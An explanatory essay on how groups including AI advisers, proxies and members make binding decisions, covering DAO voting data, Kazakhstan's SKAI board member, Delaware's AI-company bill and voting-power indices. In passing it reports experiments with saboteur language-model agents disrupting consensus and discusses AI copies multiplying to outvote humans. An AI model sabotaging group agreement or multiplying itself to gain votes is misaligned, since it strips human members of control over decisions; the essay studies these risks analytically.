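# Binding group decisions by humans and AI systems: weighted voting, deadlines and the protection of minority opinions

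## The parts of a group decision that includes AI systems

A group makes a binding decision when its members settle a question by a rule they accepted beforehand, and the result applies to everyone the rule covers, including those who voted against it. Juries, company boards and parliaments work like this. The decision rule turns the members' votes into the group's decision, but it is only one part of the procedure. Someone also has to decide who votes, who writes the proposal, how long members may debate and who carries out the result.

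AI systems can take part at many of these points. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on systems that help find out what voters want, help people delegate their votes, and design voting rules. In the vote itself, a system may give advice without voting. It may also act as an AI proxy, which votes on behalf of a particular person or organisation, or as an AI member, which casts its own vote.

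In an invented example, a hospital board must decide whether a triage AI, a system that sorts patients by urgency, may discharge patients without a doctor's review. The board has five blocs: management, physicians, nurses, patients, and a panel of three AI reviewers. Two of the reviewers run on the same base model, the general-purpose system that a developer adapts to a particular task. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats this sort of question, whether to use an AI system in a given setting at all, as the first that the people affected should decide together, and accepts that the answer may be no.

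### Binding decisions and consultation

The board's vote is a decision if the hospital must act on it, and a consultation if the hospital may do something else, however carefully the votes were counted. European Union law makes the same distinction. Under Article 288 of the treaty that sets out how the Union works (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*), a decision is "binding in its entirety", while recommendations and opinions have no binding force.

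*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale from 0 to 5 for how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 the process informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. At level 3 the authority can no longer veto the decision, so long as it is feasible and within the remit. At level 4 the authority also commits to starting such a process whenever a stated condition occurs, and at level 5 it gives up control over when and how the processes run.

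One organisation can operate at several levels. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts (level 4) but only advises on policy (level 1). Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow, is also at level 1, because Anthropic had not said beforehand on what terms it would accept the result.

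A formally binding vote can also be advisory in practice if its turnout requirement is too hard to meet. In 2012 Facebook told its users that a vote on its site policies would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters (88%) in a December vote under that rule wanted to keep the existing policies. Facebook had more than a billion users, so turnout was below 0.07%, and a binding result would have needed over 300 million ballots. Because turnout fell short, the result was only advisory, and the company adopted the new policies.

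A decision is binding when the authority commits in advance to follow it and there is some means of holding the authority to that commitment. The means may be legal, such as a statute or a contract a court will enforce, or technical. Much of the evidence on group voting comes from cases where the means are technical.

### DAOs and why they supply the evidence

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an organisation whose members vote on proposals that software then carries out. Votes are usually weighted by the number of tokens each member holds. The software consists of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers). Most large DAOs govern financial services such as lending and currency exchange, and some control hundreds of millions of dollars.

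Researchers like to study decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) because their rules are code that anyone can read and their votes are public. Few company boards or hospital committees publish anything comparable. For *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), researchers downloaded the contracts and voting data of 48 DAOs. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, compared the rules of 48 DAOs stage by stage. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, had data on 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes.

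DAO data are good evidence of how voting rules work under pressure, but weaker evidence of how colleagues argue. Votes in a DAO are mostly for sale, voters are often anonymous, and holders who dislike a decision can sell their tokens and leave, whereas a nurse or a patient cannot leave as easily.

Some DAO designs already include an AI adviser. In *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization* (2026), the members vote on how to run a building, and an assistant based on a large language model analyses the building's past data for them. Before launch, the designers must set most of the decision procedure: who can vote, the options, the delay before voting, the voting period, the quorum and each member's share of tokens.

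### From membership to appeal

The first part of a group decision is its membership. In a public DAO, anyone who buys or earns tokens may vote. The hospital board has a fixed list of members and must decide whether the AI panel votes as one bloc or as three members. According to the *frequently asked questions* on Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of meeting procedure, proxy voting does not belong in an ordinary deliberative assembly unless the law or the bylaws provide for it. Without such a provision, a patient representative could not send an AI proxy.

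The next part is the agenda, which covers who may make a proposal and how it is worded. Pahari and colleagues found 19 DAOs in which only voters above a minimum holding can start a vote, and 13 in which only certain trusted members can. Only two let anyone start one. Limits keep out spam, but if only insiders may make proposals, a majority that wants a change has no way to propose it.

The proposer's advantage looks large. Balietti and colleagues compared the options on each ballot and found that the one the proposal's author voted for received a share of the vote 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Being listed first was associated with an advantage of only 7.7 points. Part of the author's advantage comes from their own tokens. In the proposals where the researchers could exclude those tokens, the advantage fell from 45.6 points to 29.7. The researchers call this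 an association, since authors may back what they already know will pass, and weak proposals are often dropped during discussion, before any vote. Even so, it would matter a good deal whether management or the nurses drafted the hospital's motion.

Discussion needs protected time. Eleven of the DAOs impose a delay of one to seven days between proposal and voting, while eight have none, which leaves opponents little chance to organise. A minimum hearing period goes further by preventing the group from closing a decision during that time, so that participants can raise and answer objections. Under Robert's Rules of Order, cutting off debate takes a two-thirds vote, and approvals collected from board members one by one do not amount to board approval, even if every member agrees, because nobody could debate the proposal. The same objection would apply to a hospital that queried its three AI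 reviewers separately and added up the answers.

The ballot may offer yes and no or a longer list of options, and it may be open or secret. In all but one of the 48 DAOs, each vote is visible as soon as a member casts it, so late voters can see the current count. The exception, Illuvium, encrypts votes until the voting period ends and then reveals them.

Each ballot has a weight, the number of votes it counts for. In most DAOs, a member's weight depends on how many tokens they hold. Elsewhere, somebody has to choose the weights. Bachmann and colleagues argue that this choice should be made democratically, because otherwise technical arguments may override everyone else's say. Weight is a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote can change the outcome.

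The threshold is the number or total weight of votes a proposal needs to pass, and four terms recur:

- A majority is more than half of the votes cast.
- A supermajority is a fixed share larger than that, often two thirds.
- Unanimity means that every member votes in favour.
- Consensus is a state in which the group has considered the objections and no sustained one remains, which need not mean that everyone agrees.

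The last definition follows the international standards bodies, whose wording appears in Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013). They require that no important group among those affected keeps opposing a point of substance, and that the process tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A vote count alone cannot establish consensus, because consensus depends partly on how the group reached its decision.

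The total from which a majority is counted matters as much as the fraction required. Suppose five members of a twelve-member board vote yes, four vote no and three abstain. The motion has a majority of the votes cast (five of nine) but not of the membership (five of twelve). If the rule requires a majority of the membership, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A board with AI members would have to say which rule applies when a system crashes or declines to answer. Many groups also set a quorum, a minimum level of participation. In meetings this is usually a minimum number of members present, while in most DAOs it is a minimum number of votes in favour.

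A deadline closes the voting, and the default is the outcome that takes effect if the group hasn't decided by then. Most DAOs treat silence as refusal. Two of them, Lido and Frax, also use what Pahari and colleagues call reactive votes, in which a proposal passes unless enough members vote against it. For the hospital, the default determines whether a missed deadline leaves the doctors in place or lets the triage AI start work.

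The next part is the record, which often contains less than people expect. Under Robert's Rules, minutes record what the group did at a meeting, not what anyone said, so summarising the discussion is improper. Correct minutes of the hospital's vote would therefore include the result but not the nurses' reasons. A group that may want to revisit its decision has to record the objections somewhere else.

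DAOs differ most in how they execute decisions. Half of the 48 vote on the blockchain itself, where anyone can trigger the software that carries out a successful proposal. The other half vote on an outside platform, which costs voters nothing and draws more of them, but a trusted group must then carry out the result. That group can decline, so Pahari and colleagues class these votes as non-binding. The software, by contrast, will carry out any successful proposal that meets the rules, including a malicious one. Many DAOs therefore add a delay of one to three days before execution, though nine of those that vote on the blockchain have none.

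The last part is appeal, or some other way to stop a decision after the count. In 38 of the DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal once it is under way. At Venus, a lending service, most votes favoured a proposal to take control of the treasury, and the holder of the veto cancelled it, which saved the money but overrode the majority. A few DAOs use something closer to a court. Anyone can put up a deposit to assert the result of an outside vote, and anyone can challenge that assertion with a deposit of their own. Token holders of a different organisation then rule on the dispute, and the loser forfeits their deposit. The hospital's equivalent might be an outside medical reviewer with power to suspend the discharges.

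### Two kinds of minority

Suppose the physicians object that the triage AI misses early signs of sepsis in elderly patients. The board's vote doesn't affect whether they are right. Suppose instead that the nurses object that early discharges will leave them with the extra calls and return visits. The majority may accept that this is true and still vote for early discharges, because others will do the extra work.

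The physicians' case fits what political theorists call an epistemic account of voting. On this account, which Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015) takes from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, votes express beliefs about which policy is correct by a standard independent of the vote, rather than personal preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likewise separates reaching correct decisions from respecting people's right to participate. Most real decisions involve both concerns, and both can apply to the same bloc. The patients, for example, may know things about life after discharge that the doctors do not, and they also bear the risk.

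The two positions call for different protection. Members who may be right on a question of fact need time, access to the data and an obligation on the others to answer them, ideally with a trial that could show who is right. A veto suits them poorly because it protects mistaken dissenters as well as correct ones, and nobody knows in advance which are which. Members whose interests differ need some power to block, guaranteed rights or at least compensation, because a hearing alone does not protect them.

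The AI reviewers are presumably on the board because of what they can detect, not because they have a stake in the outcome, so their dissent deserves protection mainly because it may be factually correct. Their agreement also needs careful interpretation, since two reviewers built on the same base model may share a blind spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes can lead voters to make the same mistake even when no voter influences another.

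### Deciding wrongly and failing to decide

A group can fail by choosing badly or by not choosing at all. At the hospital, a bad choice may send home a patient who needed treatment. If the group never decides, people keep waiting for beds or go without a triage AI that might have been safer than the current system.

Computer scientists who study how machines reach agreement use a similar pair of terms. *Towards a General Theory of Consensus* (Fan, 2025) defines safety as the condition that no two correctly working participants decide differently, and liveness as the condition that each eventually decides. A safe decision can still be wrong, because the classical protocols guarantee only that a settled value will not change, whatever that value is. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority of AI agents may happen to arrive at the same wrong answer.

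Groups of AI agents can also fail to reach a decision, even when no member has a reason to prefer one option over another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents to agree on any number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a number, saw the others' proposals and justifications, and could revise its own. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. Of 600 runs without a saboteur, 41.6% succeeded. Most of the others reached the 50-round limit without agreement.

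Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning agents that saboteurs might be present was alone enough to lower success, from 75.4% with no mention of saboteurs to 59.1% for the better of the two models. Both models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%), so these rates are no guide to how leading systems would perform in late 2026.

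The procedure the agents followed also affected whether they agreed. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents could fail to agree even when there were few enough saboteurs that classical theory guarantees a working method exists. Adding filters from that theory, which discard extreme proposals before an agent updates its own, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

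## Whether AI systems get a vote: advisers, proxies and members

Groups of only AI agents exist mostly in experiments. In working organisations, an AI system usually joins a group of people as an adviser, proxy or member. Its role affects who sets its position, who is accountable for it and what happens when it is wrong.

An AI adviser's position depends on who configures it and who words the question. The people who vote are responsible for the decision, and they can reject wrong advice if someone notices the mistake. A proxy's position is supposed to come from the person it represents, called the principal. The principal is responsible for the vote and is the first to be harmed by a mistake, because their vote then counts for the wrong side. An AI member has no principal, and its errors directly affect the count. Its position comes from its developer's training, its operator's instructions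 and the documents it receives, so responsibility is spread over several parties, possibly none of them present at the vote.

Most boards that use AI use it as an adviser. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, mainly for planning agendas and analysis before meetings. At another company, a director asks an AI to argue against every proposed acquisition so that colleagues don't have to. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If an evenly split board agrees to accept the system's answer, the system has in effect cast the deciding vote rather than given advice, although the minutes will show only human votes.

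### SKAI, a voting member in Kazakhstan

The best documented AI member is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), which joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, on 26 September 2025. The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects the board, which the prime minister chairs.

Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. SKAI analyses regulations, the fund's documents and the board's decisions since 2008, and it runs on a closed system at one of the fund's companies. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns Alem LLM, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*. Because the state owns both the fund and the model and picks the directors, the fund's original description of SKAI as an "independent" member is hard to accept.

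*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the government's report of SKAI's first meeting, gives one example of what SKAI contributed. SKAI supplied figures, which a management report could also have contained, showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 to 721 billion tenge.

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings for which it was eligible in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said at a briefing in January 2026 that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI produces an opinion on each and votes accordingly. BAQ.KZ reported that SKAI, like the other members, had voted in favour of practically everything.

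These votes show very little about SKAI's judgement. Management and often a committee work on items before they reach the board, so most may deserve a yes. SKAI was also built around roughly seventeen years of the board's own decisions, so it may have mainly learned what the board usually does. Counting yes votes can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would give SKAI proposals with serious flaws planted in them, or old proposals that the board approved and later regretted, without the record of what happened afterwards.

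SKAI's vote could still have mattered. The board decides by simple majority, and the membership dates in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report show that it had only six human members between 26 September and 20 December 2025. If they had split three to three, SKAI's vote would have decided the question, unless the chair had a casting vote. Such a split probably never happened, given how often everybody agreed.

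### Whether the appointment was legal

QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment. The regulator replied that under Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may be a director. QAMS published the reply in January 2026. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that the regulator also said the rule applies to every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must be someone with professional judgement and personal responsibility.

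The fund had relied on a different statute, the law on the national welfare fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis for investors, Ospanov (2025) answers that this provision determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. That statute has no eligibility rule and applies general company law wherever it does not provide otherwise, so on this reading the regulator is right.

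Ospanov also raises a practical problem with absentee voting. Kazakh directors may not delegate their work, and a vote by absentee ballot is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum. SKAI cannot sign a ballot. If an employee signs for it, a court might treat that as delegation, and if nobody signs, SKAI may not count towards the quorum. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote, so the problem affects most of its meetings. A director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it in court for breach of procedure, and so can a shareholder whose rights the decision infringes. Ospanov advises investors to obtain written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it. A decision that passed by a single vote would be much more vulnerable than a unanimous one, which would presumably have passed without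 SKAI.

The fund kept SKAI but changed how it describes the role. The 2025 notice to the stock exchange called SKAI an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its sustainability report, lists SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent ones. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a chapter of the draft listing document of the fund's railway company, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform that the board has used since September 2025, which sounds much more like an adviser.

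SKAI was still on the board in November 2026, according to Birchall. On 1 December, Zhenis Kassymbek became head of the fund. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that on the same day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and gave the government a month to prepare reforms of the fund. Those reforms could affect SKAI's seat.

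### Arguments over AI directors

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li makes the case for AI directors, who would always be a minority on the board. Li argues that they could ease some known weaknesses of human boards: self-interested directors, doubtful independence, and uneven quality from one board to the next. Heminway reviews Li's paper in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026).

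Li accepts that company law would have to change first. Legislatures would need to drop the requirement that directors be natural persons and should, in Li's view, guarantee some seats for humans and set terms and voting rights for AI directors. Shareholders would gain the right to sue an AI director. Li also discusses objections, including biased training data, reasoning that nobody can inspect, an appearance of objectivity that leads human directors to defer too much, and the loss of moral judgement.

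The right to sue looks like the weakest part of the scheme. A human director who breaches a duty can lose money and reputation, and that risk is supposed to make directors careful. A judgment against a software system with no assets compensates nobody, so the system would need insurance, a reserve of capital or a company that accepts liability for it. Li's proposal builds on an earlier one by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, in which a firm rather than an individual provides board services. If such a firm supplied the AI director and were liable for its votes, shareholders would have a defendant with assets, but the firm would then be the real board member and the AI the tool it uses to do the job.

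Heminway is not persuaded that boards should appoint AI members, but asks how different Li's AI directors are from the general-purpose AI tools that human directors already rely on. The answer depends on what the humans do with the output. A director who copies an AI's recommendation onto the ballot gives the AI as much influence as a vote would, although a person remains legally responsible. People who advise boards mostly prefer to keep AI in an advisory role. Pippa Begg, whose company makes AI software for boards, told Birchall that AI might one day interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

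### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

Delaware, the most popular American state for incorporating companies, is considering a draft bill that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which would not need a board, executives or employees. Unlike SKAI, the agent would have no colleagues who could outvote it.

Each AIC would have one member, a person or another company, which puts up the capital. "Member" here means roughly an owner, not a voter on a board. The AIC could sign contracts, own property, sue and be sued. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

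Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes the scheme as a 30-month trial. Individual tests would generally be limited to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the state extends it. A committee of state officials would decide which companies may enter. Applicants would need minimum capital, built-in guardrails, and a notice telling business partners that they are dealing with an autonomous entity. The agent would also have to keep a log of its activities.

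The dispute is mainly about liability. The member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) lists exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and activities outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about. Failing to keep the company adequately funded would also remove the protection. None of these exceptions seems to cover harm that an agent causes through an ordinary mistake while doing the job the company was set up for. Injured parties could then claim only against the AIC and would recover no more than its capital and any insurance.

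Supporters argue that a separate legal identity makes an autonomous system's actions traceable and gives victims a definite party to sue. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has denied that the aim is to shield anyone from liability. In WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, the corporate governance scholar Lawrence Cunningham argues that a state with Delaware's role in company law would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies. The law professor Christopher Bruner objects that there is no overall plan for the harm they might cause.

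On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to demand documents by 9 November. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports Comer's worry that the scheme could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. The letter also raised the possibility of federal legislation to restrict what states may do. Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said he would wait for the politics to calm down. Some local legislators share Comer's concern, including state representative Frank Burns, who expects the liability protection to encourage people to use riskier models.

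The bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), and legislators return in January 2027. Under the bill, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies submit to the regulator. That would be a pity for anyone hoping to learn from the trial, because the main purpose of a trial is to find out what the agents did and what went wrong.

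### Proxies that vote for one person

An AI proxy avoids part of the accountability problem, because it casts each vote on behalf of a person. Proxies are attractive because few people can study every proposal in a large organisation, and those who hand their votes to a human delegate have little influence over what the delegate does next.

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed personal voting agents as an alternative. Each agent would infer its user's preferences from their writing, past conversations and direct statements, and cast routine votes for them. If it was unsure how the user would vote on an important matter, it would ask them and provide the relevant background. The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, has been working on similar AI delegates for DAOs, partly because so few members vote.

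The design depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure. Delegating saves no time if the agent asks the principal too often, but an agent that is confident and wrong will vote without asking. The principal will then discover the mistake only by checking votes they delegated to avoid having to look at them.

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of an AI voter on real DAO proposals, covering 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, the system collected the text, the forum discussion, the course of the voting, similar earlier proposals and market data. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then picked one option and gave reasons. Its choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The researchers took this as support for using such a system to represent or substitute for an average voter.

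Most of these votes were one-sided, with the winning option taking 99% of the voting tokens in the median case. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, agreement fell to 54.2% (58.1% on ballots with two options and 42.1% on those with more). On the remaining 3,227 proposals, it works out at about 94%. A voter who nearly always chose the obvious favourite would show a similar pattern.

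DAO-AI still matched 91.7% of outcomes when it decided at the start, without seeing the discussion or any votes, so the running count was not the main explanation for the matches. The outcomes of proposals in these organisations are apparently quite predictable.

A larger problem with using the result as evidence about proxies is that DAO-AI did not act for any particular member. It was instructed to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and the researchers compared its choices with the group's decisions. If a member votes with the majority on 90 proposals out of 100, a proxy that always backs the majority gets 90% of her votes right but gets all ten of her dissents wrong, and those are the votes for which she most needs a representative.

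The comparison with humans even counts against DAO-AI as a stand-in, because a perfect proxy would agree with the outcome exactly as often as the person it represents. If a person agrees with the outcome on 76.6% of proposals and the proxy agrees with it on 92.5% of the same proposals, the two must differ on at least 15.9% of them. This is only an illustration, since the real figures come from voters who each took part in different proposals.

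Tokens decide who wins, so matching the outcome also means matching the large holders. On the contested proposals, DAO-AI's choice had the support of 66.8% of voters but only 45.3% of tokens, on average per proposal. It was therefore closer to the ordinary voters on those proposals, which some members would welcome but the large holders presumably would not. A proper test would ask people how they would vote, hide their answers from their proxies, and report results separately for cases where the person disagreed with the majority.

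### Why people may mislead their own proxy

Even a proxy that follows instructions perfectly may not reveal what its principal wants, because the principal has reasons to give it false instructions. Suppose five hospital wards each send an AI proxy to set the maximum share of patients the triage AI may discharge. The wards' preferred figures are 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%, and the limit is the average of the figures the proxies submit.

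If every ward is honest, the result is 44%. The first ward wants 20%, so it does better by telling its proxy to submit 0, which brings the average down to 40%. The wards that want 60% have the same reason to exaggerate upwards. The instructions settle at 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, which average 40%, because no ward can then get closer to its preferred figure by changing its own instruction. The result is moderate, but every instruction is an extreme figure that no ward wants, so anyone who studied the instructions to learn the wards' preferences would be badly misled.

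Using the median, or middle figure, removes the incentive to misreport. If every ward reports honestly, the median is 40%, and the first ward cannot change it by submitting 0 instead of 20. This works because the options lie on a single line and each ward likes a figure less the further it is from its favourite. There is no general fix for choices without that structure. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when three or more outcomes are possible, any voting rule that doesn't involve chance or give one voter complete control will sometimes reward a voter for misstating their preferences.

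If a proxy is clever enough to work out the best tactical vote from its principal's true preferences, the principal can safely be honest with it. But the ballots then become tactical, and whoever has the better proxy gains an advantage. A group that allows proxies should therefore decide whether they may vote tactically, and should not treat their ballots as a survey of opinion.

### When a member can be copied

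Giving each member one vote depends on new members being hard to create. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply far faster than humans, so anyone able to copy them could create more voters. A group that gave them equal votes would then need to limit copying or allocate votes differently.

If 12 humans vote alongside copies of an AI system that all vote alike, the copies have a majority once there are 13 of them. A two-thirds threshold raises the number they need to pass a proposal to 24, but lowers the number they need to block one to 7, because 12 humans out of 19 voters fall short of two thirds. When another copy costs almost nothing, none of these numbers is much of an obstacle.

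The obvious remedy is to count something other than copies. On the hospital board, two of the three AI reviewers share a base model. Suppose also that each comes from a different company and that one manager runs the panel.

| What earns a vote | Votes for the panel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each system | 3 | Anyone can add copies |
| Each developer | 3 | Misses two companies using one base model |
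| Each base model | 2 | Hard to say when a modified model is a new one |
| Each accountable person | 1, or none if the manager already votes | People can recruit others to stand in for them |

One vote per accountable person gives the best protection against copying, since a hundred agents under one person still have one vote. The rule requires reliable proof of identity, and it protects less if companies count as persons, because somebody can then register more companies to get more votes. Delaware's AICs would need no staff, although the capital requirement and the committee would slow down anyone trying to create them in bulk. Under this rule, an AI system is in effect a proxy for whoever is accountable for it rather than a member.

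Allocating votes by developer stops one supplier from filling a panel with variants of its product, unless it splits into subsidiaries. But who sells the software is an odd basis for a hospital to allocate votes. Allocating them by base model fits better where the AI systems are there to catch mistakes, because copies of a model tend to share its errors. The hospital would need suppliers to disclose which base model they use, and would have to decide whether a model that a company has trained much further still counts as the same one.

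A group can also fix the panel's total voting weight in advance. If the AI reviewers share the weight of one bloc regardless of their number, adding copies doesn't reduce the weight of the nurses or the patients. Copies could still outvote the other reviewers inside the panel, so the hospital would want the base-model rule there too.

### Votes in their own right

None of these rules settles whether an AI system should ever hold a vote of its own. One argument for giving it a vote is accuracy. If an AI reviewer is better than the doctors at spotting dangerous discharges, ignoring it will lead to deaths, and people find advice easy to ignore. The other argument is that AI systems may have interests that deserve a say. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility that some digital minds will have moral claims, perhaps strong ones. If some do, a group that decides what happens to them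 without giving them a say would wrong them, as it would wrong excluded humans.

A group can use an AI system's knowledge to make more accurate decisions without giving it a vote. The hospital could require the board to answer the reviewers' objections in writing before closing the question, or let a serious warning suspend the discharges until someone has investigated. Either rule would give the AI's knowledge some influence while leaving people responsible for the result. A vote is a poor substitute, because the other members can outvote a correct warning without replying to it, and nobody has pointed to a decision that SKAI's vote improved.

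Neither measure answers the argument from interests, since a hearing alone does not protect them. But that argument applies only to systems that have interests, and skill at reading scans is not evidence of them. If a system did have a claim of its own, the copying problem would become much harder. Each copy might have the same claim as the original, so a rule that gave all the copies one vote between them would need a better justification than convenience. For boards like the hospital's, the stronger case at present is for AI advisers whose objections the members must answer, and for proxies only where a named person can check and correct them.

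## Weighted voting: how weights turn into power

When an AI system can vote, either for itself or on someone else's behalf, the group must decide how much that vote counts. Most groups start from equal weights. The usual arguments for unequal weights are based on stake, population, exposure to harm or competence, and only competence gives an AI member much claim to extra weight.

Companies give one vote per share because whoever has invested more has more at stake. Most DAOs apply the same reasoning to tokens. An AI system has nothing invested in the hospital. Its supplier may profit if the hospital comes to rely on AI, but that is a reason to give the panel less weight.

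Population means the number of people a member speaks for. If the hospital employs 900 nurses and 100 physicians, the nurses' delegate can ask for more votes than the physicians' delegate. An AI proxy can take on the weight of the person it represents, but an AI member has no claim to weight on this basis because it represents nobody.

Weighting votes by exposure to harm favours the patients, who may die if the triage AI is wrong. An AI member has no exposure to harm. Exposure is hard to measure, and every bloc has a reason to exaggerate its own.

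Competence is how often a member gets the answer right. By this measure, an AI reviewer might deserve more weight than any human on the board, at least for the task someone has tested it on.

Suppose the board gives management, the physicians and the AI panel 4 votes each, the nurses 2 and the patients 1. These weights roughly follow expertise and authority, and they give the most exposed group the fewest votes. A motion passes with 8 of the 15 votes.

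### Counting swings

The nurses and the patients have no influence, though the patients might expect a fifteenth of it and the nurses twice as much. Any two of the three large blocs have 8 votes together, which is enough to pass a motion. One large bloc with both the nurses and the patients has only 7, one short of a majority.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) defines it using the combinations of yes and no votes that the other members could cast. A combination is a swing for the member if the motion passes with their support and fails without it. The index is the number of swings divided by the number of combinations, which is 2^(n−1) for a group of n members.

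For each bloc on the hospital board, the other four can vote in 16 combinations. Management has a swing whenever exactly one of the physicians and the AI panel votes yes, however the nurses and patients vote. That happens in 8 combinations, so management's index is 8/16. The physicians and the AI panel have the same index, and each of these three large blocs has a third of all the swings.

Raising the threshold by one vote, to 9, changes this, because two large blocs together are then one vote short and need the nurses, the patients or the third large bloc.

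| Votes needed | Each large bloc | Nurses | Patients | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 swings (33.3%) | 0 | 0 | 16 of 32 |
| 9 | 7 swings (25.9%) | 3 swings (11.1%) | 3 swings (11.1%) | 13 of 32 |
| 10 | 6 swings (25%) | 6 swings (25%) | 0 | 10 of 32 |

With a threshold of 9 votes, the patients have as much power as the nurses, despite having half the weight. With a threshold of 10, exactly two thirds of the total, a motion needs any three of the four larger blocs to pass. The nurses then have as much power with 2 votes as the physicians have with 4, and the patients are powerless again. The threshold therefore matters more to the patients than whether they get 1 vote or 2.

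These jumps are largest in small groups, because a bloc's votes either all count together or don't count at all. With many members, power is usually closer to weight. In 1787 Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention that drafted the American constitution, feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, calculated each of the thirteen states' power and found it almost exactly proportional to weight, so Martin's objection was unfounded on that point.

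The last column of the table shows the share of combinations that pass, which the sociologist James Coleman called the "power of a collectivity to act". Raising the threshold from 8 votes to 10 lowers this share from 50% to 31%. However, a change in threshold can alter the group's ability to act without much changing members' relative power. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026), a study of possible thresholds for that body, found some that would raise the share of passing combinations from 13.2% to 20.8%. No country's power, as measured by another index, the Shapley-Shubik index, changed by more than 3.5%.

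### Influence and shares of a prize

The Shapley-Shubik index is based on a model in which members declare support for a proposal one at a time. The member whose weight brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal, and a member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Five blocs can line up in 120 orders. With a threshold of 9, each large bloc is pivotal in 32 of them (26.7%), and the nurses and the patients are pivotal in 12 each (10%).

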